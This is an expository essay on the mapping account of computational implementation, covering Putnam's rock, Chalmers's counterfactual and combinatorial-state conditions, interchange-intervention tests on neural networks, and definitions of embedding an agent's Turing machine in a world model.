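Suppose that, because of a worn part, the circuit would go from 0.8 V to 2.5 V instead of 4.6 V when the lamp is lit. The starting voltage stands for 0 and the table requires a 1, but 2.5 V doesn't stand for anything. This one case makes the implementation claim false as stated, even if the robot is never at 0.8 V when the lamp is lit.

We can make the claim true again by shrinking the ranges. If φ(0) is 0 to 0.5 V and φ(1) is 4.5 to 5 V, all four transitions hold, provided the fault affects only voltages between 0.5 and 4.5 V. However, the circuit then tolerates only a quarter of a volt of noise. Stretching φ(1) down to 2.5 V works less well, because every transition from 2.5 V then has to match the table too. If the voltage drifts from 2.5 V to 0 V in darkness, the bit changes from 1 to 0 without any light, which the table doesn't allow.

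A third option is to weaken the claim to one about probabilities, which Wolpert and Korbel's definition can accommodate. If the fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each tick, the chance that it doesn't occur in 10,000 ticks is about 37%. When the machine is computing parity, if the voltage settles at the wrong end after a fault, the bit stays wrong at every later tick until another fault happens to correct it.

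A stray spark that knocks a healthy circuit to 2.5 V is different. The spark is neither part of the circuit's own dynamics nor one of its inputs, so all four transitions still hold. The circuit still implements the automaton, but its behavior on this occasion no longer counts as a run of the automaton.

Whether a mismatch is a fault in the device or in the decoding depends on where the decoding came from. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) observes that engineers who find a large mismatch between device and description change the device, while scientists change the description. The robot's designer chose the voltage ranges beforehand, so a reading of 2.5 V means that the circuit needs repair. If a neuroscientist had guessed the ranges from recordings of a neuron, the same reading would be evidence that the guess was wrong.

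### Systems that nobody designed to compute

Wolpert and Korbel build their paper around the difference between constructed and non-constructed computers. An engineer fixes the decoding for a constructed computer in advance and then uses it, whereas a scientist studying a non-constructed computer, such as a brain, a cell or an insect colony, has to infer a decoding or impose one. The boundary is not sharp. If people altered a natural turbulent flow to carry out a chosen computation, it would strictly be a constructed computer, though most of its workings would be natural. Wolpert and Korbel also imagine finding an alien computer with its instruction manual. No human built the device, but the right decoding is known before anyone switches it on.

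A brain has no manual describing what it computes. One method neuroscientists use to infer its algorithm is to set an animal a task, assume that its brain is optimised for that task, and work back from the neural responses. Wolpert and Korbel warn that even an organism's goal can be hard to identify, let alone the computation that serves it. They therefore ask for the set of all machines that a given system implements, rather than for a single machine. Anyone who claims that an agent's thinking runs on one particular machine is choosing from that set, and needs a reason for the choice beyond the formula.

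Wolpert and Korbel prove that the set can be infinite for systems that can compute what a universal machine U computes. Given a pair (p, x), where p describes a machine and x is an input on which that machine halts, U returns p(x), the output of p on x. The physical system has a set A of starting states and a separate set B of finishing states. A map α_A gives the starting state for each pair (p, x), and a map α_B gives the finishing state for each output. When the system starts in the state for (p, x), the first state it reaches in B is the one α_B gives for p(x).

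Now choose any machine p′ and change the decoding as follows.

1. Keep only the starting states for pairs that begin with p′, and call this set C.
2. Let each of them stand for x alone, so that α_C(x) = α_A(p′, x).
3. Keep only the states in B that stand for outputs of p′, with their old meanings, and call this set D.

When the system starts in α_C(x), the first state it reaches in D is the one for p′(x), so it implements p′ under the new decoding. Since p′ could be any of infinitely many Turing machines, the system implements infinitely many machines.

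The result is milder than it sounds. Anyone who uses a laptop to run only one program and thinks of it as a machine for that program has carried out steps 1 and 2. If each pair has its own starting state, different choices of p′ use different starting states, so the proof doesn't show that a single run performs infinitely many computations. Putnam's argument that ordinary objects implement every finite automaton is far more radical. The proof covers only where a run starts and finishes. Wolpert and Korbel believe it extends to their step-by-step definition with more work, but they don't give the extension.

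Even the parity robot can be decoded in a second way. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) points out that inverting all the 0s and 1s in a conventional computer gives another physical representation. If we swap which of the robot's voltage ranges counts as 0 and which as 1, light still flips the bit and darkness still keeps it, so the transition table stays the same. But if we count darkness as 1 and light as 0 in the sensor's signals, the circuit flips its bit on reading 0 and keeps it on reading 1. The circuit satisfies the formula for this different table just as well.

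### Does a computer need a user?

Horsman and colleagues define computing as using a physical system to find out how an abstract process will turn out, so a system could satisfy the formula perfectly and still not be computing. In their example, someone adds the binary numbers 01 and 10 by encoding them as voltages, letting the hardware change the voltages, and decoding the final ones as 11. Nobody needs to work out the sum on paper, because earlier tests have given good grounds for trusting the device.

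Horsman and colleagues use a diagram much like Wolpert and Korbel's formula, in which the physical route and the abstract route must give the same result, but they require only that the two results be close enough for the purpose at hand. That tolerance is useful for continuous quantities, but two different bits are never close, so in the parity robot the only tolerance is in the width of the voltage ranges. They also require a well-tested theory of the device, a way of encoding and decoding, at least one basic operation, and something that does the encoding and decoding, which they call a computational entity. Without a computational entity, the device is only a potential computer. They compare it to an Egyptian inscription, which on their view was only potentially a communication during the centuries when nobody could read hieroglyphs.

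Horsman and colleagues argue that requiring a user doesn't make computing a matter of opinion, because whether a user is present is an objective fact. An observer can test whether a student with a calculator is putting information in and reading it out. If a cat walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, the cat isn't solving the equation, because it isn't capable of that kind of encoding. The requirement also rules out choosing a decoding after seeing the final state, because nobody can use a device to predict an answer if they must know the answer to interpret the device.

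Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, object to treating a user as essential to computation. Their subject is consciousness, but the argument applies to implementation generally. They accept that calling a transistor's voltage "1" is a convention, as is the threshold for "high". But once engineers have fixed the threshold, the device determines whether a high voltage opens a gate or changes a stored value. They therefore separate interpretation, which an observer supplies, from implementation, which shows in how the system responds to intervention. They concede that their dispute with Horsman and colleagues remains open.

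The robot's two tables differ in whether light is labelled 1 or 0, and nothing in the circuit makes either label the correct one. But under either labelling, one signal swaps the two states and the other leaves them alone, which an experimenter can confirm with a lamp and a voltmeter. It therefore seems best for implementation claims to treat tables that differ only in such labels as equivalent. This loses little for a claim about an agent's thinking, since the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on which symbols a theorist writes in the table.

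### Can an agent be its own user?

Even if computing requires a user, an agent that nobody built or consults might still compute, because Horsman and colleagues never required the user to be human or conscious. They later applied their account to organisms. In *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, Horsman, Kendon and colleagues argue that even bacteria represent information in signal molecules, which helps them adjust their behaviour, for example to improve their food supply. The molecules are arbitrary, since the same molecule has different meanings for different species. *The representational entity in physical computing* (Stepney and Kendon, 2020) extends the theory to a bacterium that computes without a human user, so on this account an agent can be its own user.

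Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, argue that the user of a computation can also be part of the machine. In a heating system, they say, the thermostat computes and the heater is its user, standing in for the engineer who designed the system. In the Apollo Guidance Computer, a small circuit calculated the parity of each word loaded from memory and triggered a reset if the parity was wrong. In this case the circuit computed and the rest of the computer was its user.

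The argument about the Apollo circuit doesn't quite apply to the parity robot, though the two are similar. Horsman and colleagues define a control system as one that compares an actual state with a desired one, and the robot has no desired state. Their argument also relies on there being a designer, and a brain has none. The bacterium is the better precedent for an agent that nobody built, because the molecule gets its meaning from the bacterium's own responses rather than from an engineer's intentions.

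In their example, a driver who keeps adjusting the car's heater for personal comfort is both the computer and the user. If the driver adjusts it to suit a passenger, the passenger becomes the user, even though the driver may sense the same temperatures and turn the knob in the same way. The driver computes in both cases, but who the user is depends on whose comfort the adjustments serve, and a description of the driver's internal states and transitions might not include that.

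The requirement also becomes much easier to meet if one part of an agent can count as the user of another. The robot's motor turns when the voltage is high. A designer could have swapped the voltage ranges and rewired the motor to match, so the code is as arbitrary as the bacterium's. If the motor's response counts as decoding, being a user means little more than reacting in a regular way to another part's states, and Ma and Kanai would count that regular reaction as a fact about the device.

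The accounts still disagree about a parity circuit that sits unwatched on a workbench, with its motor unplugged, while a lamp flashes. All four transitions hold, so the circuit still implements the automaton on the mapping account. According to Horsman and colleagues, it is only a potential computer. The equivalent for an agent would be a train of thought that never affects what the agent does. On their account, it would count as computation only if some other part of the agent decoded it.

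## Does every object run every program?

The mapping account's formula lets whoever makes the claim choose any decoding map, however contrived. In 1988 Hilary Putnam used this freedom against his own 1967 view that mental states are machine states. He argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. If he was right, a rock implements whatever automaton an agent's thinking runs on, and we learn nothing about the agent by naming that automaton.

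### Putnam's rock

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's proof in detail. The proof starts with an automaton that takes no input.

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock keep altering it.
2. Take the object from 12:00 to 12:07 and cut the time into seven minutes. The states it passes through in the first minute form a region s1 of its possible states, those of the second minute form s2, and so on. By step 1, these regions don't overlap.
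3. Pick an automaton, such as one that alternates between A and B.
4. Let A stand for "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "in s2, s4 or s6". The object has now gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.

A different automaton would need only a different grouping in step 4. Each label stands for the same set of physical states throughout, and Putnam uses the times only to pick out those sets.

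The same trick works on the parity robot's run. Let a rock pass through states s0 to s4, and call s0 and s3 "0" and s1, s2 and s4 "1". The rock then goes through 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. In an automaton without input, each state has only one successor, but here 1 leads first to 1 and then to 0, so the rock needs an input. We can supply one by leaving it under a lamp that is on for the first step, off for the second, and on for the third and fourth. Every change in the rock then agrees with the robot's table.

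Putnam treated automata with inputs and outputs separately, and made a weaker claim about them. He accepted that we can't relabel inputs and outputs at will, so a rock with no wheel doesn't implement the whole robot. But he argued that any object with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Implementing an automaton would then require no more than simulating it. Putnam concluded that if having a mind is a matter of functional organisation, it is a matter of behaviour alone.

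John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in 1990. He said that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor of the time, under a suitable interpretation of the wall's states. He concluded that computation isn't intrinsic to physics and that a computational description is always relative to an observer.

### One run out of thirty-two

The parity automaton has 32 possible runs over four readings, because the input can be any of 16 sequences and the bit can start at 0 or 1. The labelling of the rock covers one of those runs.

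Chalmers bases his reply on this gap. The counterfactual condition requires "if the system is in p, it goes to q" to hold however the system came to be in p. Putnam's construction fails this condition in two ways. First, even the transitions that did occur weren't reliable, because a slightly different breeze or temperature might have sent the rock into a different state. Putnam had argued that an all-knowing being could work out the rock's next state from its present one, but he let the being also know the outside influences on the rock during the next interval. Chalmers rightly objects that this assumes what the present state was supposed to determine.

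The second failure concerns transitions that didn't occur. Suppose that the rock does go reliably from s0 to s4, whatever the lamp does.

| Rock's state | Reading in the run | Next label | Next label required for the other reading | Label the rock would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 ("0") | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s1 ("1") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s2 ("1") | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s3 ("0") | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

It gets all four wrong. From each state, the parity automaton must go to one bit in light and the other in darkness, so a system that ignores the lamp can match the table for only one of the two readings. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam has matched a trace of the automaton, the list of states from a single run, but not its structure.

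In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, the cognitive scientist Mark Bishop (2002) drops Putnam's full conclusion and defends the weaker one that, over a finite stretch of time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. He thinks this is still enough to pose a problem. The worry behind his title can be illustrated by disabling the part of the circuit that handles bit 0 in darkness. The run 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 goes exactly as before, yet the circuit no longer implements the automaton. Chalmers acknowledges a related argument by Tim Maudlin, who doubted that blocking an idle connection could alter anyone's conscious experience.

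That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks consciousness depends on implementing the right automaton, but it seems much less serious for a claim about which machine an agent runs on. The cut circuit would respond differently in the dark, and that difference matters to someone who wants to know how the agent works.

### A clock, a dial and a logbook

The counterfactual condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. Chalmers himself shows that Putnam's result still holds for automata without input if the object has two common components: a clock, which goes reliably through a sequence of different states, and a dial, which can be set to any of several positions and stays there.

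Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial, and an automaton has four states: A leads to B, B leads back to A, C leads to D, and D leads to itself. We can label the successive clock states A, B, A, B and so on with the dial at 1, and C, D, D, D and so on with the dial at 2. The dial is actually at 1, so C and D never occur. But if it had been at 2, every state labelled C would have led to one labelled D, as the automaton requires. The only remaining problem is that the clock's last state has no successor, and a clock with endlessly many states removes it. Most objects contain something that serves as a clock and something that serves as a dial, such as marks on a rock, so most objects implement every automaton without input.

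Chalmers takes this as a sign that such automata are the wrong formalism for a mind. Without input, an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states that ends in a loop, and this structure is so simple that a clock and a dial are enough to implement it.

Inputs make a run branch, and the clock fails because it ignores them. A logbook that records every reading can replace the clock, since each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different state. For up to four readings there are 31 possible records, counting the blank one. Suppose we label a record "0" if it contains an even number of 1s and "1" if it contains an odd number. Adding a 1 to the record then always changes the label, and adding a 0 never does. With a two-position dial to represent the starting bit, the logbook matches the parity robot's transitions on all 32 runs.

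The same logbook also implements a three-state automaton if we label each record by the remainder when its number of 1s is divided by three. Chalmers proves that a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every finite automaton that has the system's input-output behaviour. His example is a device that outputs zero whatever it receives. If we add a dial and a logbook, the device implements an automaton that tests each number for primality through a long calculation and then outputs zero whatever the result. Chalmers accepts this, though he calls it counterintuitive. Putnam's second claim is therefore nearly true, since two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if both carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

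### Parts in separate places

Chalmers's remedy is to switch to a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, [S1, …, Sn], each with its own small set of possible values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the current list and the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the transitions must hold for every combination of values. Described this way, the 20-cell Turing machine has 22 components, one for each cell, one for the head position and one for the control state.

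A two-bit counter shows why the logbook trick now fails. The counter counts light ticks, starting again at 0 after 3. Each light tick flips the low bit, and it flips the high bit only if the low bit was 1. Suppose someone puts a logbook in each of two regions and both logbooks record the lamp. One region is labeled by the high bit of the number of 1s in its logbook, and the other by the low bit. The labels are right on every ordinary run, but the parts must also behave correctly when we set them independently. If we set the high-bit logbook to contain no 1s and the low-bit logbook to contain one, the labels are 0 and 1, so the next light tick should change them to 1 and 0. But the high-bit label stays 0, because its logbook records only the lamp, regardless of what the other logbook contains, and now has just one 1.

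The trick can be repaired if every region copies the whole content of every other region at each step. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers concludes that no system we could ever meet implements a complex combinatorial automaton in this way. Such a giant system is still logically possible, however, and he regards it as a false implementation that his definition wrongly admits. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring each part to be causally relevant, but leaves the details open.

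Requiring separate parts makes no difference for the parity robot. It has one bit, so its automaton has one component, and the logbook with its dial passes as easily as before. The requirement becomes demanding only as a machine gains parts that depend on one another.

Chalmers also worries that the requirement may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from place to place and keeps a pointer to it, so the value has no fixed region. But dropping the requirement for separate regions altogether removes the protection it gives. For example, suppose a knob has four positions and moves on by one at each flash. If positions 0 and 1 count as "high bit 0", and positions 0 and 2 as "low bit 0", then one moving part counts as two bits, and any system that implements the four-state automaton automatically implements the two-bit counter. Some intermediate condition seems necessary,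 but Chalmers doesn't supply one.

The philosopher Curtis Brown raised a different objection in 2012. A component's rule may depend on the entire list in an arbitrarily complicated way, so a combinatorial automaton can do in one step what a Turing machine does in millions. He concluded that it isn't a model of computation in the usual sense. Chalmers's definition still rules out the rock, but it is only as informative as the machine we apply it to. A Turing machine changes at most one cell at a time, and a claim to implement one should require the physical parts to have the same limit.

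### How much work may the decoding do?

The logbook seems like a cheat because it only stores the readings, and whoever applies the labels works out the parity by counting the 1s. According to Wolpert and Korbel, people often require, without saying so, that no serious computation be hidden in the encoding or decoding. In the most extreme violation, the encoding puts the answer into the starting state, and the physical system only has to preserve it.

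Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies complexity theory to the claim that a waterfall plays chess. Surely some map takes chess positions to states of the falling water, and later states of the water back to good moves. Aaronson asks how much computing the map itself requires. The claim has content only if the translation takes less computing power than playing chess does. If the translation program could find equally good moves in about the same time without the waterfall, then the translation program was playing the game.

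Wolpert and Korbel make the constraint precise by requiring both maps to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. They add that, in practice, nobody could set up the system or read its result in good time if the maps took longer. They admit that when the machine is itself more powerful than polynomial time, we would often want maps that match its power, which the bound rules out. They suggest that a map could instead be merely reducible to the machine, meaning that a polynomial-time program turns any request for an encoding into a problem that the machine can solve.

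This repair seems to reintroduce the original problem. If the encoding may use the machine, it can use it to get the final result and write that into the starting state, which is the extreme case the constraint was meant to exclude.

The polynomial-time bound also has trouble with small machines. Counting the 1s in a record takes one pass through it, well within polynomial time, so the bound admits the logbook as an implementation of the parity automaton. Testing a number for primality also takes only polynomial time, as mathematicians proved in 2002, so the bound doesn't clearly exclude Chalmers's zero-printing device either. For a run of fixed length, such as the rock's five states, a program can look up any labelling in a short list. Limits of this kind work well against the claim that a waterfall plays chess on ever larger boards, but for small machines we would have to compare the decoder's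 work with the machine's own work, step by step.

The robust mapping account, which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini defend in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), restricts the mapping by information instead of effort. Roughly, a physical state must carry as much information about how the computation unfolds as the computational state it maps to, and no more. This handles the small cases well. The logbook carries too much information, because the record 1011 reveals the bit's whole history, while the label "1" reveals only that the number of 1s is odd. The rock also carries too much, because its state s3 could only have come after s0, s1 and s2. The chalk robot is harder, because its old marks stay on the floor and carry information about earlier bits. Presumably only the patch beneath the robot should count as its state, in which case whether the robot passes depends on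 where we draw the system's boundary.

### The same dispute about neural networks

Philosophers could test little of what they argued about rocks and walls, but researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same question with systems they can inspect and alter completely. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each holding a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are right, but nobody specifies what the numbers stand for.

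A standard test of whether a network implements a given algorithm is to swap part of the network's internal state. In the hierarchical equality task, the network receives four items and must output whether the relation between the first two (same or different) matches the relation between the last two. A natural algorithm computes the relation for the first pair (B1) and for the second pair (B2), then compares them. To test for B1, researchers run the network on one input, replace the numbers that supposedly hold B1 with those from a run on a second input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's under the same swap. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. These swaps test the counterfactual condition because each one puts the network into a combination of states that the first input alone would not have produced.

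The numbers that hold B1 need not be those of particular neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible re-description of a layer in which one group of coordinates holds B1. They mostly use linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that, under five assumptions, some alignment map fits any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that performs the task:

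- the possible inputs can be listed;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption amounts to Chalmers's logbook, because different inputs leave every layer in different states. The last assumption is Putnam's proviso that the system must have the right behaviour. The theorem therefore extends the old result to a much richer kind of structure, with separate variables and interventions on them. This works because an arbitrary map lets any coordinates serve as the variables, so the parts no longer need their own physical regions. The four-position knob counted as two bits for the same reason.

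In experiments that went beyond the theorem, Sutter and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to over 99% accuracy on the equality task. The fit to the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with a flexible non-linear map. The non-linear map fit a second algorithm just as closely, one that computes only the first pair's relation before giving the answer. Even when the network was untrained and had random weights, the most complex map reached a fit of over 80%.

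Sutter and colleagues then used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested records the order in which the names appear and answers accordingly. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But untrained models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A model with random weights hasn't learned to track who gave what to whom, so this accuracy must have come mostly from the map, which they had trained to produce the algorithm's answers.

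Two results count against the most alarming reading. A third algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first item and computes everything else at the end, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map having too little capacity, since the network's states do seem to contain the item. The second result is stronger evidence. The learned map failed when the language models' test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, because it had fitted particular names rather than finding a general variable for word order.

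Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the framework that this result appears to trivialise. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted re-descriptions of a system's variables. The system implements an algorithm if, under one of these re-descriptions, we can group the variables so that interventions have the same effects in the system and the algorithm. They are inclined to accept this definition even when every re-description is permitted. Every such map from system to algorithm, however contrived, gives someone who knows it full control over the system in the algorithm's terms, including the ability to change one variable and leave the others alone. But they say a contrived map lacks explanatory value.

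Two small circuits for the equality task illustrate this. The first computes B1 and B2 and compares them. The second computes D1, which equals B1, and D2, which is the final answer, and then copies D2 to the output. A reversible re-description turns the second circuit into the first, because B2 can be recovered by checking whether D1 and D2 agree. But fixing B1 at "same" in the second circuit requires setting D1 to "same" and rewiring D2 to depend only on the last two items. This is a kind of control, but few people would say the second circuit had been computing whether the last two items were the same.

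Geiger and colleagues prefer to test whether the algorithm predicts behaviour on new cases. If a child who matches shapes and faces is using the first circuit's method, the same method should work for arrows once the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. The failure on new names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment suggests that this test excludes at least some contrived maps. Allowing only linear maps is attractive for similar reasons, but other researchers have trained small networks whose variables no linear map reveals. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions is too strict for one trained network, where Geiger and colleagues had found that no simple grouping of neurons worked but a rotation did.

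Calling contrived maps true but unexplanatory makes implementation claims about agents less informative. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, saying that an agent implements an algorithm gives no more information than saying that it simulates it. A more informative claim has to include the restriction on maps, whether that restriction is a condition on truth or on explanation. Geiger and colleagues mention two other candidates for the restriction. One, for which they cite Peter Godfrey-Smith, requires the states to be natural. Chalmers had set this idea aside because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could supply the restriction. The other, for which they cite Mark Sprevak among others, is an independent account of what the states represent. That would help only if we could determine what an inner state represents without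 first knowing its causal role in some algorithm, and many theories of representation start from that role.

### One machine or several?

The counterfactual condition excludes the rock and the wall. Excluding the logbook also requires a limit on the decoding, and for machines with many parts, much of that limit comes from requiring the parts to vary independently. But no combination of these restrictions ensures that a physical system implements only one machine. The two-bit counter, built with two voltages, implements the four-state counter and, if we ignore the high bit, the parity automaton. Both implementations satisfy the counterfactual condition, with separate parts and trivial decoding. Chalmers doesn't consider this a problem, since a computer can run several programs at once and every system implements an automaton with one state. On this view, Searle is right only in the weak sense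 that an observer chooses which true description to use.

Choosing the simplest description wouldn't identify the agent's machine either. By a standard theorem, all finite automata with the same input-output behaviour reduce to one smallest automaton, which they all implement. If we chose that automaton, we would again ignore everything about the agent except its behaviour, as in Putnam's second claim. Choosing the description that fits exactly is no better. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one odd input, where it gives the wrong answer. Strictly, the network implements a variant of the algorithm that includes the mistake, but the simple algorithm may explain more.

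The philosopher Oron Shagrir raises a harder case, in which one system implements two automata that are each supposed to be sufficient for a different mind. Chalmers replies that each mind would then belong to a pair of system and automaton, so one system could have two minds. On that view we also need to know when two implementations count as separate. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, adds an independence criterion for this, because he hopes to derive the probabilities of observations by counting implementations. If someone wires a second capacitor in parallel with the first in the parity robot, both hold the same bit, and the circuit could count as one implementation of the automaton or as two. The bridge transform, a construction from agent foundations, takes a different approach to the question of which programs are running.

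## How could an agent's machine be found in a model of the world?

Suppose a Turing machine is a complete model of the corridor and computes everything that happens there, including what happens to the parity robot. Nothing in the model is labelled "robot". Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm. He left the question open, remarking that intuitions about embedding had been hard to formalise.

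Soares needed to answer this question to define a test of prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff had described a game in which an agent tries to guess the next bit that an unknown Turing machine will print. Any Turing machine can be the environment in that game, because the agent is outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this separation as typical of traditional models of rational action. An agent inside its world needs a different test, because almost no Turing machine contains anything that corresponds to the agent, and it would be strange to score the agent on machines that don't. The natural choice is to use only the machines that embed the agent's algorithm, but defining that set requires a definition of embedding.

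According to *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, it is not difficult for an agent to write down a model of a world larger than itself. A program can represent an endless sequence in finite space by computing entries only when they are needed, and a model can represent a world that contains the model in the same way. Using the model is difficult, because some questions put to it have no computable answer and others take longer to answer than the agent has to make its decision. So we can suppose that the agent has the world-machine's table, and ask how it would check whether its own machine is in there.

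### One Turing machine inside another

Here A is the agent's machine and M is the world's machine, and both use only the symbols 0 and 1. A good definition of embedding should allow for three things that happen to real agents: the agent can stop for good (its own action may drop an anvil on it), the rest of the world carries on while the agent thinks, and something can interrupt the agent halfway through a computation. It would also help if a program could find embeddings quickly, and if the result depended on what A computes rather than on how its table is written.

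A can be a program that carries out one tick of the parity robot and halts. The head starts on a cell that holds the robot's bit, and the next cell holds the sensor reading.

| Control state | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | right | held 0 |
| start | 1 | 1 | right | held 1 |
| held 0 | 0 | 0 | stays | done |
| held 0 | 1 | 1 | stays | done |
| held 1 | 0 | 1 | stays | done |
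| held 1 | 1 | 0 | stays | done |

The program leaves the new bit where the reading was. M can then roll the robot forward if that bit is 1, write the next reading one cell to the right, and run the program again.

The simplest definition comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Each machine is represented as a diagram whose points are control states and whose arrows are rules. Each arrow is labelled with the symbol read, the symbol written and the move. A simulation embedding is a pairing of A's control states with M's that meets two conditions.

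1. A's starting state has a partner in M, which need not be M's own starting state.
2. Whenever p and q are partners and A has an arrow from p to p′, M has an arrow with the same label from q to some partner of p′.

A program can check for such a pairing quickly. It lists every possible pair, then repeatedly deletes pairs that fail condition 2 until every remaining pair satisfies it. If M has 1,000 control states, there are 4,000 pairs, so the program stops after at most 4,000 deletions. The embedding exists if A's starting state is still in at least one pair.

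If M meets these conditions, its table contains a replica of A, which M can run like a subroutine. M may run it once and never again, so the definition allows for an agent that stops for good. It doesn't allow for the other two things. A has a rule for each symbol in every state except "done", so its rules account for every arrow out of the replica's working states. Once a tick begins, M therefore does nothing else until it ends. As in Hutter's arrangement, the world is paused while the agent thinks.

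The definition also has a gap, because it doesn't require M ever to enter the replica. A programmer could add the robot's six rules to the table of a machine that computes the weather and leave them unreachable. The result would be a simulation embedding of the robot, even though the simulated robot never does anything. This is the reverse of Putnam's rock, which had the right run without the right structure. We could require M to reach the replica, but then the quick check would no longer work, because no program can tell in general whether a Turing machine will ever enter a given control state.

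### Letting the world carry on

A weak simulation embedding relaxes the second condition. After M makes the matching move from q, it may follow any path of arrows before it reaches a partner of p′. M can therefore do other things between two steps of the agent, such as travel between the agent's cells when they are scattered over its tape, or move a cloud while the robot is in the middle of a tick. M's diagram can also have branches that lead away from the agent and never come back, so the agent can be interrupted. The check remains quick if the program first works out which of M's control states have a path to which others.

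However, the relaxed condition is far too easy to meet, because it doesn't restrict what M does to the tape along the way. For example, suppose a machine has 36 control states arranged in a ring and always moves on to the next state, whatever it reads. On reading a 0, a state can write either symbol and make any of three moves (left, right or none), which gives six options. There are also six options on reading a 1, so there are 36 combinations, and each state in the ring can have a different one. Each control state of any Turing machine that uses the symbols 0 and 1 can then be paired with the ring state that writes and moves in the same way. After one matching step, the ring can reach any other state by going round, so every such pairing meets the condition. The ring therefore weakly embeds every such machine, including ones that play chess, even though it only cycles through its states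 in a fixed order.

So M must at least ensure that when the agent next reads its cells, they contain what the agent left there, unless something in the modelled world has changed them. Comparing the two diagrams can't express this condition, because it concerns tapes as well as control states.

Both kinds of embedding depend on how A's table is written. Embedding up to equivalence removes this dependence by requiring only that M weakly embed some machine A′ that computes the same function as A. But checking whether a given piece of M is equivalent to A means deciding whether two machines compute the same function, and no program can do that in general, even if both machines always halt. For any machine T, we can write a program that, given a number n, runs T for n steps and prints 1 if T has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts. If T never halts, and only then, it computes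 the same function as a program that always prints 0, so a general test for equivalence would solve the halting problem.

Even if the test were possible, it would wrongly identify the running-bit program in M when M contained only the recounting one. For a claim about how an agent thinks, the dependence on A's own table therefore seems closer to an advantage than a fault.

### An agent written on the tape

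All these definitions require A to appear among M's control states. Suppose M is a universal machine with the robot's table written on its tape. M's own table contains only the routine that looks up and applies other machines' rules. If we replace the robot's table with a chess program, M's control states and arrows stay the same, so any comparison of A's diagram with M's gives the same result whether or not the robot is in the world.

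This objection is serious because most realistic worlds are of this kind. If M's table serves as the laws of physics, it has no special rules for robots. A robot is an arrangement of matter governed by those laws, so we should expect to find it on the tape.

The remedy is to match A's configurations with M's, using a decoding map. For a universal machine, the map can read off the last complete record of A's configuration and be undefined while M is copying out the next one. The condition is then the one Wolpert and Korbel set for physical systems, except that M replaces the physics and the number of M's steps per step of A varies. This answers the objection, but contrived decodings such as the logbook's are as much a problem in a model as in a physical system. Testing is easier in a model, because anyone with M's table can set M's tape however they like and see what follows, whereas an experimenter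 can test only a few of the states a physical robot might have been in.

### A world with the same rule everywhere

In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues look for the agent in the world's state from the beginning. Their world is a countable set of cells, all but finitely many of them blank. It is computationally universal and uniformly local, meaning that every cell follows the same rule and depends on only finitely many cells. All cells update at the same time, so an agent runs alongside everything else without any special provision.

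Conway's Game of Life has both properties. It is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. To work out a cell's state after one step, we need that cell and its 8 neighbours, which form its boundary. For two steps, we need the cell and the 24 cells around it, and for k steps the boundary is a frame k cells thick. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life only to show that such worlds exist, and they don't suggest that anyone program an agent in it.

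They define an embedded automaton by three sets of cells and two functions. The input cells X, the output cells Y and the internal cells Θ hold values that we can write as x, y and θ. One function gives the output and the other gives the new internal state:

y = π(x, θ)

θ′ = u(x, θ)

In a corridor built from Life cells, θ would contain the robot's bit, x the light and y the signal to the wheel. One update of the agent may take many steps of the world.

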